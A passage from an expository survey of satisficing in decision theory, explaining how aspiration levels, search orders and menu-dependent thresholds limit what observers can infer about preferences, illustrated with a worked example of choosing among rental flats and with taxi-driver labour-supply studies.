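The level must also stay the same through all the choices that make up one displayed ranking. The observer needs to know which choices the woman made at the same level, but not what made her more demanding on Monday, or even that it was a Monday. For example, when she takes a from a menu of a and d, she views a first, so this choice alone doesn't show that she prefers a to d. The observer can infer that a is better only because she passed over a for c at the same level, which means that a was unsatisfactory and she must have looked at d as well.

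That inference can be wrong if her level drops during the day. Suppose d were worth 6.5 instead of 5. In the morning, at level 7, she passes over a and takes c. In the afternoon, at level 5, she chooses between a and d, views a, and takes it without seeing d. An observer who assumes she made both choices at the same level will wrongly conclude that she prefers a to d.

If the level may change from one choice to the next, an observer can infer only that when the woman passes over one flat and takes a later one, she prefers the later one. With the flats at their original values, an observer who saw enough choices would learn that c is better than a and that c and d are both better than b, which leaves five of the 24 rankings. But even this inference requires the level to stay the same within a single search, and Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to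 find. If the woman turns down a at level 7, gets discouraged, and accepts d at level 5 without reconsidering a, she has passed over a better flat for a worse one.

### A level drawn at random each time

Kovach and Ülkü model a chooser who draws a new aspiration level at random for each choice. The chooser goes through the menu in a fixed order, takes the first option that reaches the level, and takes nothing if none does. They show that two simple axioms on choice frequencies characterise the model.

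Let F(v) be the probability that the aspiration level is v or lower. If the first option on the list has value u, the chooser takes it with probability F(u). The chooser reaches and takes a later option of value u only if the level is above m, the value of the best earlier option, and no higher than u. The probability of this is F(u) − F(m) if u is greater than m, and zero otherwise.

Suppose the woman can choose only between a and c and sees a first. Her level is at most 6 on 70% of occasions, between 6 and 9 on 20%, and above 9 on the remaining 10%. She then takes:

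- flat a 70% of the time, because it is good enough and comes first;
- flat c 20% of the time, when a falls short and c doesn't;
- neither flat 10% of the time.

She takes option a more than three times as often as option c, although c is better. If the agent had shown c first, she would have taken it 90% of the time and never taken a. Anyone who assumes that people choose better options more often, as most systems that learn from behaviour do, would wrongly conclude that she prefers a to c.

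An observer who knows the order can avoid the mistake. The chooser takes c after seeing a only when her level lies between their values, which can happen only if c is worth more. So when she sometimes takes each of two options, the one she sees later is better, however rarely she takes it. An observer who doesn't know the order can't rank the two flats from this menu alone, because two explanations fit the same figures of 70%, 20% and 10%. In the true one, the chooser sees a first and c is better. In the other, she sees c first and a is better, with a level that c reaches on 20% of occasions and only a reaches on another 70%.

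Menus with a single flat would show which story is true, because she is free to refuse. Offered only a, she takes it 70% of the time, and offered only c, 90%. In the false story, the figures would be 90% for a and 20% for c. Once the observer knows that c is better, he can also infer the search order, since she would sometimes take a from the pair only if she saw a first. If she had to take something every time, she would always take a flat offered alone, and these menus would provide no evidence.

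How often she leaves with nothing gives an observer another test of the model. She does so only when her level is above the value of the best flat on the menu, so adding a worse flat doesn't change how often she refuses. She refuses both a and c 10% of the time, exactly as often as she refuses c alone. If her tastes varied instead, she might dislike a on some days and c on others, and would turn down the pair less often than either flat by itself.

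Kovach and Ülkü report that recovery is generally incomplete, but that choice frequencies identify both the preference and the list order in a special case of their model. The formula shows one way recovery can fail. If the level never falls between the values of two options, choices don't reveal which is better. Suppose the woman's level is 5 on 70% of occasions, 7 on 20% and 10 on 10%. She accepts a and d equally often when the agent offers each alone, and when both are available she never takes the one she sees second. The observer learns that c is the best, that b is the worst, and that she sees a before d, but not whether she prefers a or d. With perfect recall, a single day at level 7 would have revealed that too, because she would have gone back and chosen between them. Without it, she walks away and doesn't reveal how she ranks the flats she has turned down.

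Kovach and Ülkü also show that their model is a special case of the random utility model. Each aspiration level produces a fixed ranking, with the satisfactory options first, in list order, then taking nothing, then the rest. As with random search orders, an analyst who used a random utility model would predict the choices between a and c perfectly but wrongly attribute them to changes in taste. The analyst would conclude that the woman likes a best on most days.

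### Survey respondents who change their rules

Surveys that ask people to make many similar choices in a row provide evidence that standards drift. *Accommodating satisficing behavior in stated choice experiments* (Sandorf and Campbell, 2019) reanalysed an online survey from 2010 in which 343 people in the Republic of Ireland each made 12 choices between two trays of chicken breast fillets, with the option of buying neither. The trays differed in price, region of origin, and standards of food testing, traceability and animal health.

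In theory, standards could rise or fall over such a sequence. Respondents might settle for less as they tire. But as they learn the task and what they like, they might find good options more easily and become more demanding.

Sandorf and Campbell drew up 944 possible rules, such as taking the first tray from Ireland, or the first one with enhanced testing that costs no more than €4. They couldn't see the order in which people looked at the trays, so they assumed that everyone read from left to right, never went back, and bought nothing if neither tray was acceptable. They then checked which rules fitted each person's choices.

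About 14% of respondents kept to at least one rule through all 12 choices, most often the rule of taking the first Irish tray. Sandorf and Campbell also looked at the two halves separately and found that 26% kept to a rule in the first six choices and 34% in the last six. The share whose choices fitted a rule of taking the first tray from either Ireland or Great Britain rose from 4% to 9%, which suggests that some people became less particular about origin. Rules that accepted only cheaper trays also became more common, so some respondents seem to have become more demanding about price.

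Comparing the halves with each other is more informative than comparing them with the full sequence, because short sequences fit rules too easily. There are 531,441 ways to make twelve choices among three responses, and 944 rules can account for fewer than 0.2% of them. There are only 81 ways to make four choices, so it is not surprising that more than half of the respondents fitted some rule in each block when Sandorf and Campbell divided the survey into blocks of four. They acknowledge that satisficing is harder to detect in shorter blocks.

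Their statistical models don't clearly favour drift either. Most models that combined satisficing with maximising fitted the data better than the matching model in which everyone maximised. But they fitted best when each person had to keep the same rule throughout, and worse when the rule could change once or twice. Among the models that also allowed for differences in taste, the one in which the rule could change twice fitted worse than maximising alone. This may be because, with shorter blocks of choices, the models classified many people as following a rule when they were really weighing up the trays. Even someone whose 12 choices all fit one rule may be a maximiser, since a person who cares about Irish chicken far more than anything else will also take the Irish tray each time. The survey makes drift plausible, especially between the two halves, but it can't show how much any one person's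 aspiration level moved.

### Taxi drivers and their income targets

A much longer dispute about moving targets concerns taxi drivers, who can decide when to go home. In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. Standard theory predicts the opposite. The researchers suggested that drivers aim for a certain income each day and stop when they reach it. A driver with a target of $200 would work ten hours at $20 an hour but only eight at $25.

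An income target resembles an aspiration level in that both determine when a person stops and an observer sees neither, but a driver with a target isn't taking the first good option. Each fare brings the driver closer to the target, whereas a satisficer who turns down a poor flat is no closer to a good one. A driver who stops early also doesn't miss a better fare in the way that the woman misses flat c. The driver earns less and has more free time, and can weigh one against the other. In the models economists have fitted to the data, drivers do this and maximise, but money matters more to them below the target than above it. The taxi studies therefore can't show that anyone satisfices. They are useful here because they show how hard it is to identify a personal standard that changes.

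Farber (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, estimated drivers' targets from their decisions to stop. He found that a target may affect when a driver stops on a given day, but that the same driver's target varied substantially from day to day and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. He concluded that targets were unlikely to play an important role. When targets vary this much, knowing that drivers have them does little to predict when they will go home.

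Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers’ Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed Farber's data and argued that they could explain much of this instability. Farber had assumed that each driver's average target was the same on every day of the week, although drivers earned more from Thursday to Sunday. Crawford and Meng instead assumed that drivers aim for what they expect to earn, and estimated that expectation from each driver's average earnings on earlier shifts on the same day of the week. They also assumed that drivers have a second target, for hours worked.

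They then compared days when drivers' early earnings were above expectations with days when they were below. On good days the decision to stop depended strongly on hours worked, and on bad days it depended on income. In both cases, the target that mattered more was the one the driver reached second. After a good morning, a driver reaches the income target early and keeps working until the usual hours are up. After a bad morning, the driver works past the usual hours to reach the income target. If targets played no part, early earnings shouldn't affect whether the decision to stop depends more on hours or income.

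Farber returned to the question with records of all New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, he found that drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings, as standard theory predicts. But Thakral and Tô report in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021) that Farber's analysis showed a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers working less when they earned more per hour.

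Thakral and Tô suggest that these results can be reconciled if the target moves during the day. Using data on more than 170 million trips from 2013, they looked at drivers who had just finished a trip after eight and a half hours of work. If such a driver had earned 10% more than usual that day, the probability of stopping was about 3% higher. If all the extra money had come in the last hour, the probability was about 10% higher. Extra money from the first four hours made little or no difference.

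A target that stayed fixed all day couldn't produce this pattern, because a dollar earned at nine in the morning brings a driver as close to it as a dollar earned in the afternoon. Neither could a target that adjusted at once, since no driver would ever get ahead of it. In Thakral and Tô's model, the target after each trip is

new target = θ × old target + (1 − θ) × expected earnings for the day,

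where θ is between 0 and 1, and a higher θ means slower adjustment. They estimate θ at about 0.84. At that rate the target takes in about 40% of a surprise within an hour and about 90% within four hours. A driver who makes an unexpected $50 therefore has a target about $20 higher an hour later, and is $30 ahead of it. After four hours the target has risen by about $45, and the driver is only $5 ahead and has little reason to go home early.

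This would explain why studies that assumed a single target for the day found only weak effects. The dispute continues, though. *Taxi Drivers’ Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examines drivers in Singapore who lost income when passengers cancelled bookings or failed to turn up. Because these losses are largely due to luck, they provide a cleaner test of income targeting than ordinary variation in earnings. The drivers' responses were consistent with income targeting.

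If aspiration levels adapt as quickly as the New York targets seem to, an observer can't safely assume that a person made all their Monday choices at one level. It would help to know what changes the level. In *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, Dupas and Robinson asked 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya how much cash they needed each day, and found that many treated that day's need as their target. Their targets changed from day to day, but the drivers could report why. An observer with similar information about a satisficer could group the choices the person made under the same pressure, and would have better grounds for assuming that they were made at the same level.

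## When people differ in their aspiration levels

Observers usually have sales or rental records of many people who each chose once, and these records don't show what anyone looked at or in what order. If everyone agrees on what the options are worth, an observer can still use the records to put an upper limit on how many people have high aspiration levels. If tastes differ as well, the records don't even show which option people like best.

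### What each person could have chosen

Epstein and Patel (2024), in *Identifying Heterogeneous Decision Rules From Choices When Menus Are Unobserved*, develop a general method for data of this kind and apply it to satisficing. There, people agree on the value of every option but have different aspiration levels and search orders, and the observer sees neither. Anyone who finds nothing satisfactory takes the last option.

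Suppose a developer is letting many flats of three kinds. Everyone values the low kind at 3, the middle kind at 6 and the high kind at 9, like flats b, a and c. Leaving aside anyone whose level is above 9, there are three types of chooser:

- People with a level of 3 or less accept anything. They take the first flat they see, so they could end up with any of the three.
- People with a level above 3 and up to 6 reject only the low flat. They could end up with the middle or the high one.
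- People with a level above 6 and up to 9 insist on the high flat and always take it.

The method starts from these lists of possible choices. For any group of options K, the people whose whole list lies inside K must have chosen something in K. The share of people who chose from K therefore can't be smaller than the share whose list lies inside it:

λ(K) ≥ Q({d : C_d ⊂ K}) for every group K,

where λ(K) is the share of choices that fall in K, Q is the distribution of types, and C_d is the list for type d.

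This condition applies when the observer knows nothing about search orders. Epstein and Patel prove that it is both necessary and sufficient. Whenever a distribution of types satisfies all the inequalities, some pattern of search orders would make that population choose exactly as observed. The observer therefore can't rule out any of these distributions without further data or assumptions.

### Twenty, thirty and fifty per cent

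Suppose 20% of people take the low flat, 30% the middle one and 50% the high one. Only two of the inequalities matter here. When K is the high flat alone, at most 50% of people can insist on it. When K is the middle and high flats together, at most 80% can reject the low flat, including those who insist on the high one. A population in which 40% insist on the high flat and another 45% reject only the low one would violate the second inequality, because 85% would never take the low flat. At most 15% could then have taken it, but 20% did.

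These choices set no lower limit on how demanding people are. Everyone might accept any flat, with 20% seeing the low one first, 30% the middle one and 50% the high one. At least 20% must accept any flat, because only people who would do so take the low one. So if the developer started showing everyone the low flat first, the share taking it could be anywhere from 20% to 100%.

People with aspiration levels above 9 find none of the three flats satisfactory. Under Epstein and Patel's fallback rule, they take the last flat they see, which could be any of the three. The data would then also fit a population in which nobody finds any of the flats satisfactory, so the limits of 50% and 80% apply only to levels that some flat can meet. With perfect recall, these people would instead go back to the high flat and count towards the 50%. If they left without a flat, they wouldn't appear in the letting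 records.

### What it helps to know about search orders

Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes a way of working in which researchers begin with what the data alone imply, then add assumptions and report how much each one narrows the answer. Epstein and Patel's method suits this well, because it allows for partial knowledge of search orders. One version starts from a best guess, ρ_d(K), of the probability that type d chooses something in K. The observer also picks a number ε between 0 and 1 for how far the guess might be wrong. The condition becomes

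λ(K) ≥ Σ Q(d) × [(1 − ε) ρ_d(K) + ε × 1(C_d ⊂ K)] for every group K,

where the sum runs over all types and the last term is 1 if the type's list lies inside K and 0 if it doesn't. Setting ε to 1 gives back the condition for complete ignorance. A smaller ε raises the right-hand side, so fewer distributions pass.

Suppose the observer guesses that all viewing orders are equally likely, and that nobody has a level above 9. If the guess is exactly right, people who accept anything take each flat a third of the time. Only they take the low flat, and 20% of the population took it, so they make up 60% of the population. Another 30% of the population took the middle flat, and people who accept anything account for 20 of those 30 percentage points. The other 10 points come from people who reject only the low flat. They take the middle flat half the time, so they make up 20% of the population. The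 remaining 20% insist on the high flat.

If ε is 0.25, people who accept anything take the low flat between 25% and 50% of the time, so they make up between 40% and 80% of the population. The table compares these cases with one in which everyone views the flats from low to high. The people counted as rejecting the low flat include those who insist on the high one.

| What the observer knows about search orders | Accept anything | Reject the low flat | Insist on the high flat |
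|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20–100% | 0–80% | 0–50% |
| Roughly random (ε = 0.25) | 40–80% | 20–60% | 0–33% |
| Exactly random | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Always from low to high | 20% | 80% | 50% |

The last two rows each give a single answer, and the answers are far apart even though the choices are the same. If the developer always shows the cheapest flats first and the observer assumes random viewing, the observer will think 20% of people insist on the high flat when 50% do. Collecting more choices wouldn't correct the mistake. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) makes the related point that no amount of data on choices from a single menu will show how common each type is if the types don't behave differently enough.

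### When people disagree about what is best

So far the observer has known that everyone ranks the three kinds of flat the same way. Suppose instead that some people care most about space and others about a short commute, and the observer doesn't know who prefers what. If everyone might accept any kind of flat, the inequalities no longer rule out any distribution of rankings, whatever people choose. For example, every tenant might prefer the kind of flat that only 20% of them took.

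Epstein and Patel show that the same thing happens if people maximise but may have had only one option. A satisficer who accepts anything is similar, because they take the first option they see.

To learn about tastes, the observer has to assume that people are not too easy to please. Suppose everyone's standards rule out their least favourite flat, and everyone can always find a better one. Then nobody who took the low flat ranks it last, so at most 80% rank it last. By the same reasoning, at most 70% rank the middle flat last, and at most 50% rank the high one last.

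Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, reach the same kind of limit without assuming satisficing. They assume that each person compares at least κ options and takes the best of those. The researcher has to know or assume κ, which must be at least two. They leave open which options people compare and whether this depends on their tastes. With n options, a person takes one of her n − κ + 1 favourites. If κ is 2 and there are three flats, she takes one of her top two, which gives exactly the limits above. With 20 flats, the observer learns only that nobody took their least favourite. If people may have looked at just one option, the model has no empirical content unless the researcher can put an upper limit on how many people did so.

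Barseghyan and colleagues learned considerably more when they applied the method to households' choices of car insurance deductibles. Much of the extra precision comes from further assumptions, including that households maximise expected utility and that their risk aversion follows a distribution of a known form. Some earlier studies had estimated implausibly high risk aversion from insurance choices, and researchers had mostly responded by changing their models of how people evaluate risks. Barseghyan and colleagues found that low risk aversion could explain the data if households chose from only some of the deductibles, as more than three in four must have done.

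### Adding menus

Observers can also compare people who face different menus. Kashaev and Aguiar's model, in which tastes and attention both vary, covers satisficers with different tastes and aspiration levels, as long as neither the levels nor the search orders depend on the menu. In this model, an observer can learn about tastes if adding an option makes an existing one more popular. For example, if flat a becomes more popular when c is added to the menu, a can't be everyone's least favourite. But Kashaev and Aguiar show that if adding an option never makes an existing one more popular, an observer can learn nothing about preferences from the choices.

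Satisficers of this kind always produce the uninformative pattern. Each of them chooses like a maximiser with a false ranking, so a new flat can only take tenants away from the others. The model allows for these people, but the observer can't learn from their choices what they like.

Comparing menus is also risky if different menus go to people with different tastes. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives the example of a delivery platform whose users are half sushi lovers and half pizza lovers. The platform adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and lists it for 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. The ordinary sushi restaurant then gets 90% of the orders where the expensive one is listed and 10% where it isn't. Everyone has ordered their favourite, but the expensive restaurant seems to have made the ordinary one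 more attractive. Wang proves that any choice data can come from maximisers if menus depend on tastes in this way. An estate agent who shows better flats to fussier clients creates the same problem.

Knowing how many people saw each menu helps us infer their preferences. In Wang's example, half of all users saw each one, so 45% of all users ordered ordinary sushi from the longer menu and 5% from the shorter one. Everyone else ordered pizza when ordinary sushi was available. If people order what they like best, exactly half prefer ordinary sushi to pizza.

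### Adding prices

Price changes can reveal more, because the observer knows how much dearer or cheaper each option has become. Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle (2021), in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration*, show how this works for insurance. Suppose there are two policies, a cheap one with a high deductible and a dearer one with a low deductible. Everyone considers the dearer policy, but only a share φ of people consider the cheap one. People differ in their risk aversion, and at any given price there is a single cutoff: those below it prefer the cheap policy and those above it prefer the dearer one. This assumption is called single crossing. The share of people who take the cheap policy is then

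φ × F(c),

where F(c) is the share of the population whose risk aversion is below the cutoff c.

As premiums rise, the gap between the two policies widens and the cutoff moves up, until everyone would prefer the cheap policy. Anyone who still doesn't take it can't have considered it, so if 80% take it at that point, φ, the share who consider it, is 0.8. If 40% take it at some lower price, then F(c), the share who prefer it at that price, is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Repeating this at many prices gives the whole distribution of risk aversion.

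This works only if prices vary widely and independently of tastes, and if whether people consider a policy doesn't depend on its price or on their tastes. With at least three policies whose prices vary separately, consideration can depend on tastes. But the researchers then assume that everyone considers at least two policies, because otherwise any set of choices could be explained by people who each considered only one.

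Satisficers can easily violate these assumptions. Suppose the landlord of flat a raises the rent, and its value to the woman falls from 6 to 5.5. Her aspiration level is 5, so she still takes it without looking further. Another increase lowers its value to 4.5, so she rejects it, continues down her list, and takes c. An observer who assumes she was comparing a and c all along will conclude that c is worth between 4.5 and 5.5 to her, when it is worth 9. The rent at which she gives up a reveals her aspiration level, not how much she likes c.

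For some purposes observers don't need to separate tastes from attention. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, study how much money would make up for a price change. Suppose the rent on one kind of flat goes up by £100 a month. The share of people who need at most £50 in compensation is the share who would choose something else if the rent and their income had both gone up by £50 instead. This holds whether people overlooked the other flats or disliked them, because an overlooked flat affects choices in the same way as one a person wouldn't take at any price.

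But the result requires each person to consider the same options before and after the change, and the woman doesn't. The second rent increase leads her to move from a flat worth 5.5 to one worth 9, so she gains from it, apart from the extra viewings. Bhattacharya and Martin's formula can't give a gain from a price rise. They also give bounds for when people consider fewer options as prices go up, as shoppers do when they filter search results by price. Those bounds don't apply to the woman, because she looks at more flats when her rent goes up.

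## When the aspiration level depends on the options available

So far, the woman's aspiration level has not depended on which flats are on the market. But someone who can compare two flats carefully may settle for one that looks about right when there are forty. If her aspiration level depends on the flats available, adding one that nobody wants can change which of the others she takes.

### Why the level might move

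One reason is that large menus are hard to survey. Tyson (2005), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior*, suggests that people fail to perceive some of their own preferences when a choice is complicated. Tyson assumes that if someone can tell on a long list that flat c is better than flat a, they can also tell on any shorter list that includes both, but that they may miss the difference on a long list even if they can see it on a short one.

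Frick (2016), in *Monotone threshold representations*, cites a 1982 experiment by Naresh Malhotra in which people described their ideal house and then chose among hypothetical ones. They picked the house closest to their ideal 34% of the time from menus of 15, but only 23% of the time from menus of 25. Some of that drop may occur because a longer menu is likely to include more houses nearly as good as the best, rather than because of choice overload.

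The options a person sees first can also set the standard. *Order-k Rationality* (Barberà, de Clippel and colleagues, 2019) describes a chooser who looks at a fixed number of options without taking any, then takes the next one that beats the best of them. If none does, she goes back to the best of the sample. Suppose the woman samples two flats. If they are a and b, her standard is 6 and she holds out for c. If they are b and d, her standard is only 5, so she takes a if she sees it before c. This is the only way she can miss c, so she gets it 11 times out of 12 if all viewing orders are equally likely.

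### Settling for something close to the best

Frick's model expresses the level as a distance from the best option. An option x on menu A is satisfactory if

(value of the best option on A) − u(x) ≤ δ(A),

where δ(A) is the distance the chooser tolerates on that menu. Frick assumes that this distance never shrinks when options are added. Suppose the woman tolerates a distance of 1 on menus of two flats, 3 on menus of three, and 4 on the full menu.

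| Menu | Value of best flat | Distance | Aspiration level | Satisfactory flats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 9 | 1 | 8 | c |
| a, d | 6 | 1 | 5 | a, d |
| a, c, d | 9 | 3 | 6 | a, c |
| a, b, c, d | 9 | 4 | 5 | a, c, d |

Suppose also that she sometimes takes each of the satisfactory flats (full support), and that the observer sees enough choices to know which ones she never takes. She sometimes takes a from the full menu, which includes c, but she never takes a when the choice is between a and c. She has therefore revealed a preference for a over c and for c over a, which violates the weak axiom. If her aspiration level were fixed, she would either sometimes take a from both menus or never take it from either.

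The observer can still compare an accepted option with a rejected one on the same menu. If c reached the level and a didn't, c must be better, whatever the level was on that menu. The menu of a and c shows that c is better than a, the menu of three shows that both are better than d, and the full menu shows that all three are better than b. Together these comparisons give her whole ranking, whereas a fixed level of 5 would leave six possible rankings. When she takes a from the full menu, the observer doesn't learn whether a or c is better, because both were good enough.

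Frick's assumption about the distance also allows an inference from what the chooser rejects. She accepts flat d when the only alternative is a, but not once c is added. Adding c can't have made her tolerate less distance from the best flat on the menu, so the best flat must now be better, which means that c is better than both a and d. Frick proves that choices fit the model exactly when these two kinds of comparison never form a cycle. The comparisons don't always determine the whole ranking. Frick gives an example with four options in which two rankings remain possible even though the observer knows what is acceptable on every menu.

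Some people would fail Frick's test because they become fussier as the menu grows. Suppose someone accepts either flat from any pair but only c from a menu of a, c and d. In Frick's model, adding d to a and c can make a unacceptable only if d is better than c, yet this person accepts c and rejects d. This could matter in practice, since Barberà and colleagues report that the aspiration levels Caplin and colleagues estimated in their experiment rose with menu size. In Frick's model, the level can rise only if the best option improves by more than the distance grows.

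Tyson's model is stricter than Frick's. When a menu grows, the level may rise only if it rises above everything on the old menu. The woman breaks this rule, because adding c to a and d raises her level from 5 to 6, which excludes d but not a. Frick illustrates how this could happen with a shopper who ignores price differences of less than 10 cents. The shopper would take either of two similar candy bars priced at 99 and 95 cents. If a third costs 87 cents, the shopper notices that the 99-cent bar is more expensive, but still finds the 95-cent bar acceptable.

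The woman may stop before she sees the best flat on the menu, so it may seem odd that her aspiration level depends on it. Frick avoids this problem by assuming that people consider the whole menu but can't distinguish finely between the options. Barberà and colleagues instead assume that people know what is available but not where to find it. A car buyer, for instance, may know which models and colours are on sale but not which dealer has them.

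### Differences too small to notice

If the distance is the same on every menu, Frick's model reduces to one that Duncan Luce proposed in 1956. *Revealed preference and satisficing behavior* (van Rooij, 2011) discusses Luce's example of a coffee drinker who can't tell 100 grains of sugar from 101, or 101 from 102, and so on up to 5,000. If indifference carried over from each pair to the next, this person would be indifferent between 100 grains and 5,000.

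Suppose the woman doesn't notice differences of 4 or less. She is then indifferent between b and a, and between a and c, but she prefers c to b. Her noticeable preferences form what Luce called a semiorder, which has three properties:

- No option is noticeably better than itself.
- If x is noticeably better than y, and z is noticeably better than w, then x is noticeably better than w or z is noticeably better than y.
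- If x is noticeably better than y, and y is noticeably better than z, then any option w is noticeably worse than x or noticeably better than z.

The last property holds because x and z are more than 8 apart, so w can't be within 4 of both. The second holds because the distance between x and w plus the distance between z and y is more than 8, so at least one of those distances is more than 4.

Van Rooij derives semiorders from satisficing without assuming blurred perception. He defines "better" in terms of which options count as "good" on each menu. If the chooser only divides options into good and not good, the natural consistency conditions lead to an ordinary ranking, in which indifference is transitive. To get a semiorder, van Rooij lets the chooser sort options into good, bad and neither, and calls x better than y if x is good and y is bad when they are the only two options. On a menu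 of a, b and c, the woman could call c good, b bad and a neither.

The weak axiom combines two conditions, and Luce's and Tyson's models each keep a different one. In Luce's model, an option that is acceptable on a large menu is also acceptable on any smaller menu that includes it, because removing options never raises the value of the best one. Tyson's model drops this condition but requires that, when a menu grows, either all the previously acceptable options stay acceptable or none do. Frick shows that anyone who satisfies both conditions and fits the growing-distance model is a maximiser.

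### Choosing from the top few

Barberà and colleagues use ranks instead of distances, requiring only that a choice from menu S be among the chooser's k(S) favourites on that menu. The observer sets k, for example at 2 for every menu or at a fifth of the menu's options.

Suppose the observer sees the woman take flat a when all four are available. If k is 1, she is a maximiser, and six rankings remain possible. If k is 2, 12 remain, because a could be first or second. If k is 3, 18 remain, and if k is 4, all 24 do.

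Several habits lead to the same restriction, that the woman always ends up with one of her top two flats. She can sample two of the four flats and then take the next one that's better than both, compare any three and take the best, or take the first of her top two that she comes across. Barberà and colleagues show that an observer who doesn't know the search order can't distinguish between these habits.

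Choices from different menus can together reveal a preference that neither reveals alone. Suppose there is a fifth flat, e, and k is 2. The woman takes a from a menu of a, b, c and e, and c from a menu of a, b, c and d. If b were better than a, then c would have to be worse than a, because at most one flat on a menu can be better than the one she takes. But then a and b would both be better than c, and she couldn't have taken c from the second menu. By the same reasoning, b can't be better than c. So she must like b less than both a and c.

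To test the theory, the observer ranks the options from the bottom up, starting with those the person never chose. The observer can add an option if, for every menu S from which the person chose it, at least |S| − k(S) of the other options on that menu are already ranked. The choices fit the theory if and only if every option can be ranked this way. In the example, b, d and e go at the bottom. The observer can then add flats a and c, because she chose each from a menu that included two of those three. Someone who chose each of the three flats on a menu at different times would fail the test with k equal to 2, because the worst of the three has no flat below it.

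This is about as easy as checking the strong axiom, which is the special case where k is always 1. But testing whether people always choose their second-best option is much harder. Barberà and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard, so no known method stays practical as the data grow.

### How an unwanted flat can help another

A letting agent may be able to make flat c more popular by advertising a worse one. Suppose the flats differ in size and in travel time to work:

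| Flat | Size | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| a | 40 m² | 10 minutes |
| b | 60 m² | 45 minutes |
| c | 70 m² | 30 minutes |
| d | 90 m² | 70 minutes |

Flat b is smaller than c and further from work, but larger than a. In the attraction effect, which Joel Huber and colleagues described in 1982, adding b to a menu of a and c makes more people take c. In the compromise effect, which Itamar Simonson described in 1989, adding d makes more people take c, which is now in the middle on both size and travel time. *Categorize and randomize* (2024) illustrates both effects with a choice of cars in which buyers trade quality against economy.

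Both effects violate regularity, the condition that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. They therefore can't occur in random utility models or among satisficers whose aspiration levels and search orders don't depend on the menu. *Adaptive stochastic search* (Aguiar and Kimya, 2019) shows that satisficing can produce both effects if the search order is random and the aspiration level depends on the menu.

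Suppose 100 people value the flats as the woman does and see them in random order. If their aspiration level is 5 and only a and c are available, half take a and half take c. Now suppose a third flat raises the level to 7 for 40 of them, so that only c satisfies them, and leaves it at 5 for the other 60.

| Menu | Take a | Take c | Take the added flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | 50 | 50 | – |
| a, b, c | 30 | 70 | 0 |
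| a, c, d | 20 | 60 | 20 |

When b is added to the menu, the 60 people still split equally between a and c, because b doesn't satisfy them. When d is added, they split three ways. Flat c gains in both cases because the 40 people who have become more demanding go from taking it half the time to taking it every time. If the distribution of search orders is the same on every menu, a person who sometimes takes a and sometimes c from the pair can't become only slightly more likely to take c. A modest shift in the totals therefore requires a mixture of people.

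The model allows these effects but doesn't explain why adding b or d would raise anyone's aspiration level, since size and travel time play no part in the calculation. If people had a level of 7 for the pair and 5 once b was added, choices of c would fall from 100% to 50%, and adding b would have helped a, the flat it resembles less. Because the model allows both the attraction effect and its opposite, it can't predict which flat the agent should advertise.

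*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) uses the attributes directly. In one of its models, an option on a menu of three earns a credit of 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6 for coming first, second or third on an attribute, and its share is the average of its credits, weighted by attention. With full attention to both size and travel time, a and c each get half when only they are available. When b joins, c gets 5/12, a gets 4/12 and b gets 3/12, so c overtakes a even though c's own share falls. When d joins instead, all three flats get a third. The model therefore can't produce the compromise effect, but its restrictions allow an observer who sees choices based on one attribute at a time to uniquely identify how people rank the options on each attribute and how much attention they give it.

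### What the observer loses when the level is free to move

In Kashaev and Aguiar's model, a flat that becomes more popular when another is added can't be everyone's least favourite. This inference fails if the aspiration level depends on the menu. Suppose everyone has a level of 5 when choosing between a and b, and so never takes b. If adding c overwhelms them and lowers their level to 3, b becomes acceptable and a third of them will take it, even though they all like it least.

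What the observer learns from a fixed set of choices also depends on how freely the level can move. Suppose the woman tolerates a distance of 4 on every menu. She accepts every flat on any menu, except that she rejects b whenever c is available. An observer who assumes that the distance never shrinks can infer that c is the best flat and b the worst, which leaves two possible rankings. An observer who lets the level take any value on any menu can't infer that c is best, because the level might have risen when c was available. This observer learns only that b is the worst, which leaves six.

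Both observers know exactly which flats she rejects on each menu. To know this, they need many choices from each menu as well as full support. Barberà and colleagues point out that with only one choice from each menu, an aspiration level that can change freely between menus has no testable consequences, because the woman might find every flat acceptable.

A satisficing model fits even more behaviour if it adds a second criterion for choosing among the acceptable options. Tyson (2015), in *Satisficing behavior with a secondary criterion*, studies criteria such as how noticeable an option is. Manzini, Mariotti and Tyson (2013), in *Two-stage threshold representations*, prove that if the aspiration level can depend on the menu in any way, such a model fits every possible set of choices with one choice per menu.

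To apply their proof to the flats, suppose b is the most noticeable, followed by d, a and c, and the woman's preferences run in the opposite order. On each menu, let her aspiration level be the value of the flat she took. Any other flat that reaches this level is better, and therefore less noticeable, so she notices the flat she took before any other acceptable one. The same argument works for any of the 24 orders of noticeability, so her choices don't rule out any ranking of the flats.

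## Experiments and estimates that separate satisficing from maximising

Final choices alone reveal little about whether people satisfice, so researchers have recorded what people do before they settle on an option, such as which options they pick provisionally, what they look at, and how long they take.

### What provisional choices reveal

*Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) uses choice process data, a record of how a person's provisional choice changes before the final one. Suppose the agent lets the woman reserve a flat while she keeps looking, and switch the reservation at any time. On a day when her aspiration level is 7, she reserves a, switches to c, and stops. If she looks at one flat at a time and always reserves the best she has seen, she must prefer c to a. The observer can infer this without knowing the search order, because the woman must have seen both flats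 to switch from a to c.

The switch also shows that flat a fell short of her aspiration level. If she chooses flat a from another menu with the same aspiration level, she must have looked at every flat on that menu and liked a best.

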